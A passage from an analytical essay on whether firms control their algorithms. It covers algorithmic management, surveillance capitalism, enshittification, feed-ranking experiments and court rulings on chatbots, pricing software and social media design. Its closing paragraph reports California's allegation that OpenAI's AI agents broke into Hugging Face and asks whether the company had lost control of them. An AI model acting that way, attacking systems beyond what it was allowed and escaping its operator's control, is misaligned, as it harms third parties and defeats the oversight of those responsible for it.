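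A record of how often reviewers overruled the software would be better evidence, though not conclusive, since reviewers should seldom overrule very accurate software. An auditor could add 50 known false alarms to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only two, the software is effectively making the decisions.

### When the excuse is true

A depot manager or support agent who says "The system did it, and I can't change it" may be telling the truth. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that algorithms can increase the power of management as a whole while reducing the power of individual managers. They stress that an organisation chooses where to use an algorithm and whether to apply its recommendations automatically. *Algorithmic Management* quotes a study of Amazon which found that management there "consists of executing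 decisions based on data analytics". A manager who works this way may be unable to explain a worker's score, especially if it comes from a learned model, and may not be allowed to ignore it.

The excuse is therefore accurate about the manager, who can't help the worker, but it is misleading because it suggests that nobody else at the firm can either.

*Algorithmic Management* describes research on wearable devices in labour-intensive workplaces, which found that the devices' effects depended on workers' bargaining power. Where workers had little, the devices led to more standardised tasks, fewer decisions for workers and smaller staffs. Where workers had strong bargaining power, the standardisation made the work less intense. This is good evidence against the excuse that technology determines how firms treat workers, because it shows that managers could use the same devices differently when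 workers were able to insist on it.

In *The Ghost of Middle Management*, Vertesi and Enriquez (2025) offer a different reason to take the excuse seriously. They argue that researchers have relied too much on the factory as a model for platforms. Factory owners used machines to help managers supervise workers, whereas platforms left out middle managers from the start. The platforms' software took over the parts of the managers' job that are easy to calculate, such as assigning trips, and nobody took over the rest.

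Vertesi and Enriquez draw on interviews with 40 drivers for Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app. The drivers did much of the missing work themselves, without pay. One spent four or five hours every morning trying to get a delivery shift, because the app released shifts at random times. Drivers also trained one another in online groups. If a bridge has washed out, a courier has to find another route and may then be penalized for arriving late. A depot manager would probably have heard about the bridge and cancelled the penalty.

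In that example, nobody decided to punish the courier for avoiding a flooded river. Vertesi and Enriquez think workers can't contest such penalties less because of "purposeful despotism" than because there is no manager. The excuse is therefore partly true, since there may be no boss behind the app who made the decision. But the firm chose to do without managers who could hear about such penalties. It saves their salaries and could hire some.

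An excuse can also become truer over time. Suppose Uber's software flags 1,000 drivers a month for fraud and is wrong about 50 of them. If reviewers approve every case without speaking to the drivers, Uber's records will show 1,000 confirmed frauds. If engineers then use those records to train the next version of the software, it will learn to flag more drivers like the innocent 50, and its accuracy will look perfect. Executives could sincerely believe the system works, and the complaints that would correct them would have gone into an accountability sink.

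This would be a real loss of knowledge, and it is the strongest support platform work offers for the view that humans have lost control. But Uber could have ended it with little effort. If reviewers had properly investigated 100 randomly chosen flagged drivers each month, they would have found about five mistakes.

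## Surveillance capitalism and enshittification: theories that put the owner in charge

In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, defended storing people's searches by saying that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time." Like the excuse that drivers hear, this statement makes a business decision sound like a fact about the technology. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, calls it misdirection. Zuboff (2019) argues that Google's way of making money depends on keeping these records, though a search engine can work without them.

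Zuboff and the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow developed the two best-known theories of why platforms treat people badly. Both blame the firms, but they disagree about where the firms' power comes from.

### Zuboff's mechanism

Google at first used records of what people typed and clicked to improve its search results. After the dotcom crash its investors wanted revenue, and around 2001 Google began using the same records to predict which advertisements people would click on. Zuboff calls data beyond what a service needs to improve itself "behavioural surplus". She calls the predictions made from it "prediction products", which firms buy in "behavioural futures markets". The first of these markets was the auction for advertising space. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

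Suppose a shoe shop offers Google $1 per click and a travel agent offers 50 cents. If 2% of people click on the shoe advertisement, Google earns an average of 2 cents each time it shows the advertisement. If 6% click on the travel advertisement, Google earns 3 cents, even though the travel agent offered less. Google therefore profits from predicting who will click, and more data improves its predictions.

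According to Zuboff, firms first wanted more data, then more varied data, such as people's locations, voices and moods. They then learned that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. If a well-timed prompt raises the travel agent's 6% to 8%, Google earns 4 cents instead of 3. Zuboff's examples include the game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits, and software that disables a car when the driver misses an insurance payment.

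Zuboff describes the goal of all this as certainty, but advertisers pay for a higher chance of a sale, which is not quite the same thing. Google may be almost certain that a vegetarian won't click on an advertisement for steak, and making that person even more predictable would earn it nothing. Zuboff accepts that advertisers have always tried to influence people, and says the new part is automatic, continuous monitoring, which lets firms do it to whole populations.

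### Who runs Big Other?

"The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet," Zuboff writes. The Houston driver who spoke to Human Rights Watch used the same image, but his puppet masters were people. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) had already named the network of sensors, software and markets "Big Other" and called its power "distributed". Big Other records what people do and steers them towards whatever is profitable. Unlike Orwell's Big Brother, it has no ruler and operates regardless of what anyone believes.

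Taken literally, this is closer to the lost-control view than to the owner-power view. But Zuboff also writes that knowledge and power rest with "surveillance capital", and that the complex systems have interests behind them. Big Other is probably best understood as a name for what many firms have built, each for its own profit, which is consistent with the owner-power view.

That view is harder to reconcile with Zuboff's claim that the firms can't stop because competition locks them into ever more intensive methods. In *'The goal is to automate us'*, an interview with Naughton (2019), she compared asking them for privacy to asking a giraffe to shorten its neck, because the demand threatens their survival. If that were true, owners could not change the effect without endangering their firms.

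Apple provided a partial test in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue from this in 2022, and still made a profit of about $23 billion that year. This shows that Meta could survive with much less surveillance, but not that it could do without it altogether, since it could keep using what it learned inside its own apps.

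### Doctorow's life cycle of a platform

Doctorow coined "enshittification" in 2022 for a three-stage process. A platform first treats its users well. Once they are locked in, it makes their experience worse to benefit business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once these customers are locked in too, it takes most of the value for itself.

Amazon is one of Doctorow's main examples. Low prices and fast delivery attracted shoppers, and the shoppers attracted sellers. Amazon then charged the sellers more and sold the best places in its search results. Doctorow found that advertisements filled the entire first screen of results for "cat beds" and half of the first five screens. He estimated that sellers paid 45% of their revenue in fees. He says Amazon also stops them from charging less elsewhere, so people who shop at other stores pay for the fees too.

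The more a platform locks its users in, the worse it can get before they leave. Suppose a social network is worth 10 points to a user and its best rival is worth 6, but she would lose 3 points by leaving because her friends would stay behind. The network can keep her as long as it is worth just over 3 points to her. If she could move to the rival and still message her friends, she would lose nothing by leaving, and the network would have to stay above 6 to keep her.

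Even locked-in users have a breaking point, so the strategy works only "in measured amounts", as Pixel Envy's *Enshittification* quotes Doctorow. This assumes an owner who can make the product slightly worse, watch what happens, and stop in time. The platform dies in the last stage of Doctorow's cycle, presumably because the owner misjudged how much people would take, so the theory allows for owners who lose control, but only at that stage.

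Donoghue's *Enshittification by Cory Doctorow* quotes a passage from Doctorow's 2025 book in which he names four things that used to restrain platforms. Competition meant that unhappy customers could go elsewhere. Regulation meant that a firm that cheated people might be penalized. Interoperability, the ability of one product to work with another, let people protect themselves with tools such as ad blockers. Technology workers were the fourth restraint, because skilled engineers were hard to replace and could refuse to build things they thought were wrong.

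Doctorow (2024), in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, argues that these restraints fell one after another. Weak antitrust enforcement let firms buy their rivals, and the few that remained found it easier to get what they wanted from regulators. The law made it risky to build tools that alter someone else's app. Then in 2023 the industry laid off about a quarter of a million workers, according to Washington Monthly (2025), which made it harder for those who remained to refuse. On this account, executives were no greedier than before, but nobody could now stop them from doing what they had always wanted to do.

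*Enshittification* (Doctorow, 2025) applies the theory to Facebook, Amazon, the iPhone and Twitter, and has a chapter on how Uber sets drivers' pay. Doctorow uses the word "twiddling" for a platform's ability to change prices, rankings and pay quickly, and differently for each person. A supermarket would have to replace its shelf labels to do this. Bernoff (2025), in *Enshittification; AI common sense; academia's crisis*, points out that the book's remedies are the same four restraints. The economist Paul Krugman likes the theory but, in *The General Theory of Enshittification*, says the phenomenon isn't new, though it seems to matter more than it used to.

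### Monopoly, mind control or ordinary capitalism

Doctorow wrote a short book in reply to Zuboff and summarized it in *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020). He shares her alarm about the technology firms but thinks she believes too much of their advertising. In a passage quoted by Podchaser, he says that a firm that shows advertisements for cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders has just found the right audience and isn't controlling anyone's mind.

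Success rates can make such targeting look like persuasion. Suppose that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are cheerleaders, and two of them need a new uniform. If the shop shows its advertisement to everyone, 0.2% of viewers buy. If it shows the advertisement only to the cheerleaders, 20% buy. The success rate is a hundred times higher, but the same two people buy uniforms. Some of Zuboff's evidence has this weakness, since it comes from people with a reason to boast. A drugstore chain's chief data scientist told her that even if the technology worked on only "five percent of people", it made them do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, but he would have needed a control group to know that.

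The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of the dispute, "I think it's both" (*Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, 2020). The two explanations are compatible, because a monopolist can collect more data and may use it to stay ahead of rivals. But they suggest different remedies. Breaking Facebook into ten companies would address Doctorow's complaint, but all ten could still track people.

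The writer Evgeny Morozov makes a different objection in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*. He says Zuboff explains nearly all of Google's profits by what it takes from users, a habit he calls "user-ism". He compares Google with Spotify, which also collects a lot of data and shows advertisements to people who don't pay. Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, while Google's parent company made $41 billion. Morozov thinks a large part of the difference is that Spotify pays for the music it plays, while Google pays nothing to most of the websites it indexes. Google also spent $27.5 billion on research and development that year, so to him it looks like an ordinary capitalist firm that makes a product.

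This is a good objection to the idea that data alone explains Google's profits, but free indexing can't fully explain them either. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, also indexes websites without paying them, and earns far less. Morozov's argument is also about where the money comes from. If Google is an ordinary firm, its executives control it as they would any other firm.

### Do feeds change people's minds?

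One of Zuboff's examples of behaviour modification is an experiment Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Facebook hid some emotional posts from their feeds to see whether moods would spread. Moods did spread, but only slightly. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by about one word in a thousand.

Larger tests of political effects took place around the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had switched on emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the normal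 feed may have been milder than usual. Even so, the result seriously challenged the view that ranking controls people's opinions.

But the experiment tested only what happens when ranking is switched off for people who have used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. The other quarter had chosen the chronological one, and moving them to the ranked feed changed their views:

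| Measure | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to ranked feed | Effect of the opposite move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | +0.9 points |
| Thought the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | −1.0 points |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | −0.8 points |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +0.2 points |

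None of the effects in the last column was statistically significant. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the ranked feed moved people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the answers followed a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The feed didn't change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

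The accounts people follow probably explain why switching the ranking off did so little. X's ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). People who had moved to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never moved, so switching back would not have undone the change. If something similar happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment started too late to detect it.

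The evidence has limits. Only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently to ranking. The overall effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. The change also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little effect on Democrats.

Other trials point to similarly modest effects. Piccardi and others used a browser extension to re-rank X users' feeds for ten days in 2024. Moving hostile political posts down made people feel about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and moving them up made people feel about two degrees colder. In a 2018 study, people who left Facebook for four weeks became 0.16 standard deviations less polarised on policy.

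Feeds can therefore change opinions, a point that Doctorow's jokes about mind-control rays obscure. These effects are much weaker than the control Zuboff describes, but Lazar's arithmetic suggests that small shifts could still matter in a close election. However, the X experiment doesn't show that the owner wanted the change. Musk owned the platform in 2023, but Huszár and colleagues had already found a tilt to the right under its previous management.

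### Did Google and Amazon make search worse on purpose?

Doctorow's theory is that owners knowingly lower quality, which makes it easier to test against companies' own records. Washington Monthly refers to Google's "strategy to degrade search quality" as though it were an established fact. The claim comes largely from 2019 emails that became evidence in *United States v. Google*. The company's advertising side wanted more searches because they meant more advertisements. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, worried that his team was "getting too close to the money". He pointed out that Google could easily get more searches by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search twice.

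The emails show that Google's executives understood the temptation and that at least one of them objected, but not that Google gave in to it. Google says that its advertising systems do not affect its unpaid results.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside its results. He found that a 2020 Google study had shown the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This fits Doctorow's account of lock-in very well. But Mehta did not find that Google had deliberately made its results worse, and he called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine."

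The findings on advertising prices are stronger evidence that the owner is in control, because Google chose the changes to its auction, measured the results and kept the extra money. In a simplified version of that auction, the winner pays just enough per click to beat the runner-up. The travel agent in the earlier example is worth 3 cents per showing and the shoe shop 2 cents, so the travel agent pays 2 ÷ 0.06, or about 33 cents a click. If Google adjusts its formula so that the shoe shop counts as 2.5 cents, the travel agent still wins but pays about 42 cents. Mehta found that Google had raised prices through adjustments of this general kind, in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake them for the auction's normal ups and downs.

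In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

The claims against Amazon are so far only allegations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and antitrust agency, and a group of states sued the company in September 2023. They allege that Amazon filled its search results with advertisements that its own staff classed as "defects" because they had little to do with what shoppers wanted. In one example from the complaint, people looking for water bottles saw an advertisement for buck urine, which hunters use to attract deer. The FTC also alleges that Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told his executives to accept more of these defects because the advertising income was worth more than the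 lost sales.

If the FTC can prove this, it will be one of the clearest examples of an owner knowingly choosing a worse product, comparable to Facebook's rejection of ranking fixes. The complaint also describes a pricing program called Project Nessie, which predicted where other shops would follow a price rise and raised Amazon's prices there. The FTC says the program brought in more than $1 billion and that Amazon switched it off during busy shopping periods, when more people were watching. If so, Amazon had control over the program and was willing to use it.

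Amazon denies breaking the law and says the FTC has badly misrepresented Nessie. It says the program was an attempt to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned Nessie years ago. The judge allowed most of the case to go ahead in 2024 and later set the trial for February 2027.

### Harms that cost the owner

Both theories explain why an owner would harm other people for money, and why it might let a profitable effect continue even if nobody planned it. They are much less useful for explaining effects that surprise and harm the owner.

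Zuboff describes companies that know far more than the people they watch. Facebook knew a lot about its users, but its own privacy engineers couldn't say where all of that data had gone. This doesn't refute her account of the business, since a firm can make money from data it has lost track of, but it does make the firm look less in control.

In Doctorow's theory of enshittification, the owner makes the product worse on purpose, a little at a time, and benefits from each step. This does not describe Musk well, since he spent hours on Grok's instructions and failed to get the answers he wanted. With more competition, xAI might have suffered for Grok's behaviour, but Musk still would not have known what to write in the instructions.

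Supporters of either theory could reply that every company makes mistakes, and that explaining them doesn't require a special theory of capitalism. This is fair for Zillow, which misjudged the housing market as many investors have before. It is less convincing for the ranking fault that Facebook's engineers took five months to trace. Banning surveillance or breaking up the company would not have helped them find it.

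## How courts and regulators attribute an algorithm's conduct to the firm

A court can hold a firm liable for a system's fault even when the firm's engineers can't explain it. It does so through attribution, which means legally treating what the system did as the conduct of a person or firm. The idea is much older than software. As Soh points out in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs, a landlord for a tenant's nuisance and a keeper for an animal's bite.

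Legislators have also considered making the machine itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Legal and technical experts objected that this overestimated the robots' abilities. In 2020 Parliament called such a status unnecessary, because the damage nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system.

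### Why paying is different from controlling

The keeper of a tiger must generally pay for the harm it does after escaping, even if he built a strong cage and locked it. Lawyers call this strict liability because it doesn't depend on carelessness. Courts apply it to tigers partly because even careful keepers can lose control of them. A judgment against the keeper is therefore no evidence that he controlled the tiger when it attacked.

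Soh says attribution rules usually rest on control, which seems to count against this argument. The keeper chose to own a tiger and decided where to keep it, but this is control over whether to take a risk, like the drunk driver's control over his first drink. The dispute about algorithms is mostly about what the owner can do once the system is running. Strict liability helps with at most the first of the four control questions, because it shows that the owner chose to run the system.

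Findings about what a firm knew are more useful because they help show whether the firm could foresee an effect and whether it learned of that effect. A finding of malice can also show this. Most rulings on algorithms contain neither kind of finding.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid having its chatbot's conduct attributed to it at all. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page of the website stated that Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

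Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and he awarded C$650.88 in damages.

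The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. It may have followed a script, which an employee could have checked for the mistake before any customer saw it, or it may have been a learned model that nobody could fully check. Rivers didn't need to know which to decide the case. His decision is a good answer to firms that blame their chatbots, although it doesn't bind other courts, but it contains almost no evidence about how much control the airline had. The best evidence is a February 2023 email in which an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

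### Trades that nobody knew about

Some legal questions depend on what a party knew, and these are hard to answer when two programs made the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal addressed this problem in 2020 in a dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and the trading firm B2C2.

B2C2's software made offers automatically on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had set it to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin per unit whenever the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal price. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with hardly any other offers. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their debts, and it bought ether for them at the best price available. That price was B2C2's, about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

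A contract may be void if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But no person at either firm knew about these trades when they took place. The court decided that when a program follows fixed instructions, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. It found that he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

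The court also said that knowledge gained after the programming counts. If the person running a program learns of the mistake before the trade and lets the program continue in order to profit, a court can treat that person as having known about it. The same reasoning could apply to a petrol station owner who keeps using the pricing software after learning why margins have risen.

The judges found that nobody had planned the trades, so the case is some evidence that owners can lose control of an outcome. But the loss of control was brief and avoidable. A witness for Quoine conceded that the exchange could have taken many of the missing precautions, including a circuit breaker to stop trading when there were no normal offers.

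SCL's *Explainable machine learning* notes that the court's test may not suit learned models. If a model had set the price of 10 bitcoin by itself, the programmer would have had no reason for it that a judge could examine. A judge could still ask what the firm's tests had shown about the model's general behaviour and whether anyone had read the results.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

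Two firms can also each say that the other made the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for an explanation. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

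The European Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the information. European law therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, such as the customer's explicit consent.

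It is less clear that a score is a decision, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023). In ordinary speech it probably isn't, just as an exam mark isn't a university's decision to reject someone. But if the university rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, applicants need to know how the examiner marked them.

The ruling also suggests that some control had moved from the bank to SCHUFA. A bank that relies on SCHUFA's score may not know why it turned a particular customer away, although it can see how many of its borrowers repay and can stop using the score. SCHUFA knows the factors and their weights, so people there still had the understanding that the bank had given up.

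### Landlords who use the same pricing program

American antitrust law bans agreements that restrain competition, so plaintiffs must show something like a common plan; similar prices aren't enough. Renters and the US Justice Department argued that landlords had such a plan when they used software from RealPage, which collected confidential data on rents and vacancies from competing landlords and recommended what each should charge. Ten landlords in a city who tell the same consultant their rents every week and ask him what to charge next could be pricing together even if they have never met.

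A federal judge in Tennessee let the renters' main claims go ahead in December 2023, and in 2025 a group of landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle. In November 2025 RealPage, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed with the Justice Department to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. It may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data is at least a year old.

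Whether firms share data matters a great deal in these cases. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software but apparently did not share confidential data through it. If firms used programs like those in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, which had access only to each other's prices, there might be no agreement for a court to find, and customers who overpaid might have no claim against anyone.

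Liability and control therefore do not always coincide. A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was not in control of it. An owner who knows that two independent programs are keeping prices high, and could easily set prices by hand, may have full control but no liability.

### Negligent design and the finding of malice

The plaintiff in K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube was a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, who said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers avoided it by suing over design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The companies pointed to evidence of abuse at home in her medical records and said her therapist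 had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The jury only had to find that her compulsive use was a substantial factor, not that the platforms were the only cause.

In March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and found that both Meta and YouTube had acted with malice, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in early June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

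The finding of malice matters more to the question of control than the $6 million. A firm can be negligent about a danger it never noticed if a reasonable firm would have noticed it. Malice in California requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant intended to cause injury or acted with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted this way or approved it. The jury saw internal documents and heard from executives. If the verdict survives the appeal, it will be a finding that senior people at both firms knew about a danger and accepted it, which strongly supports the owner-power view.

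However, it supports that view mainly for the features the lawyers chose. An engineer can switch off autoplay much more easily than control what a learned model shows a lonely twelve-year-old, and Section 230 gave the lawyers a reason to say less about what the model shows.

### What Facebook knew about its own promises

The day before the verdict in Los Angeles, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for young people. In August the judge added $567 million to address the harms and ordered changes, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

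A separate case in New Mexico, about privacy and other promises to Facebook's users, produced a much larger penalty. In September a jury found about 43.9 million wilful violations of the state's consumer protection law, and in October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that he found Facebook had kept making promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. Facebook had said it would tell users when apps misused their data, but it did so for two apps out of thousands.

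In *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, Schuettler (2026) reports that the judge called Meta's deception intentional. Meta calls the lawsuit "a tax on speech" and expects to win on appeal. Its lawyers also argued that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the penalty, but it is not evidence about what Facebook knew.

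These findings concern what Facebook knew, including that it couldn't do what it had promised. This is consistent with the memo in which its privacy engineers said they lacked adequate control over how the company used data. The ruling gives each view some support, because executives chose to mislead people, and one of the things they misled people about was how well the company controlled its own systems.

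### What the settlements leave undecided

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Other reports give up to $18 billion and 48 states. The agreement ended an Oakland trial in its second week, probably before Zuckerberg would have testified.

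The next trial in Los Angeles was to test two teenagers' claims. TikTok and YouTube settled with both first. Meta settled with one a few days before the trial and with the other on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. The terms are confidential.

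When a case settles, no court rules on what happened. A settlement is not an admission of liability and sets no precedent, the law professor Carolina Rossini told Bansal (2026) for *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*. Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner, thinks Snap settled because it feared what its documents would reveal. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks social media companies are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict.

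Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from the size of a settlement which one is right. Suppose a company thinks it has a 70% chance of winning at trial, but losing would cost $100 million and the trial itself $5 million. Going to trial would cost it $35 million on average, so settling for $25 million would make financial sense even if it had done nothing wrong.

Lawyers for both sides had also hoped to learn from these trials. A judge picks a few test cases out of thousands to show how juries react. By November, more test cases had settled than had gone to trial, which left the public with few findings and kept many documents out of open court.

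### Is a feed its owner's speech?

The verdicts have also alarmed some critics of Meta. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that design can't be separated from content, because nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even with the same infinite scroll and autoplay. It adds that every website has to decide how to present what people post, so if such choices count as product design, Section 230 protects almost nothing, and small sites could suffer most. The law professor Eric Goldman similarly calls the line between design and publishing "illusory".

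The example of paint shows that interesting posts are necessary for the harm, but design may be necessary too. If the girl would have stopped at midnight with the same posts but no autoplay, then autoplay contributed. The objection is stronger as a warning about how far courts will go, since a ranking is both a feature of the product and a judgement about what people should read. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the idea that owners have lost control, because Goldman describes the companies' settings as editorial decisions, which implies that somebody made them.

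In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority said that the First Amendment protects a platform when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, though it sent both cases back to the lower courts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but asked whether any human makes an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", tell it to remove hateful content, and let a language model work out what is hateful. She didn't answer the question. The majority also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

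The answer should probably depend on whether the owners review the model's decisions. If they check 1,000 of them and rewrite the model's instructions where they disagree, the result will reflect their views fairly well. If they never check, the model's interpretation will determine what their chosen word means.

Eight weeks later, in Anderson v. TikTok, a federal appeals court relied on Moody to let part of a mother's lawsuit against TikTok continue. TikTok had recommended a video about the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, to her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah Anderson, who died trying it. The court reasoned that if a platform's ranking is its own expression, its recommendations are its own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. It attributed the recommendation to TikTok without finding that anyone there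 had picked the video for Nylah. In 2025 another appeals court took the opposite approach, treating Facebook's recommendations as ordinary publishing, which Section 230 protects.

A platform that calls its feed its own expression may gain First Amendment protection but, in some courts, lose Section 230 immunity. If it says instead that no human chose the recommendations, it may keep the immunity but risks losing the constitutional protection. Because these statements affect the platform's liability, they are weak evidence of who controls the feed, as were Uber's statements about who closed drivers' accounts.

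### Rules now arriving

Several new measures would make firms answer for their systems more often. They stood as follows in the first days of December 2026:

| Measure | What a firm must answer for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Closing a worker's account without a human decision, among other things | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury or damage from a defective product, now including software | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
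| EU Digital Services Act | Failing to assess and reduce the risks of a very large platform | In force, with a first fine in December 2025 |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Inadequate safeguards on AI agents | Filed on 16 November 2026, no ruling |
| SAFE AI Act | Unintended actions by a developer's model against third parties | Discussion draft in the US Congress |

The Platform Work Directive requires human reviewers who have the training and authority to overrule the software, and it forbids platforms from punishing them for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. A reviewer like those in Kraków would have more power under these rules, if national governments enforce them. The directive applies to platforms through national law, so a driver's protection depends on what each country has passed.

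The Product Liability Directive is the closest of these measures to the rule about tigers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The EU's legislators have therefore answered Matthias's question about who pays, without disputing that a machine that keeps learning may be unpredictable. Courts may also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it, so an inexplicable model could make a firm easier to sue. The directive doesn't cover lost income alone, so it wouldn't help a driver whose app had closed his account.

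The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for harm that their ranking systems may cause. The European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million, to X for other breaches, which were paid blue ticks that misled users, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. X challenged the fine in court. In February 2026 the Commission told TikTok of its preliminary view that the app's addictive design broke the law, which TikTok rejected. The duty to look for harm could change the evidence in later disputes, because a firm that has reported an effect would struggle to claim that it didn't know about it.

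California sued OpenAI over agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could agree and also conclude that OpenAI had lost control of the agents, since safeguards are supposed to prevent such a loss. Such a ruling would support the owner-power view that the company could have foreseen the attack and the lost-control view that it did not control the agents when the attack happened.

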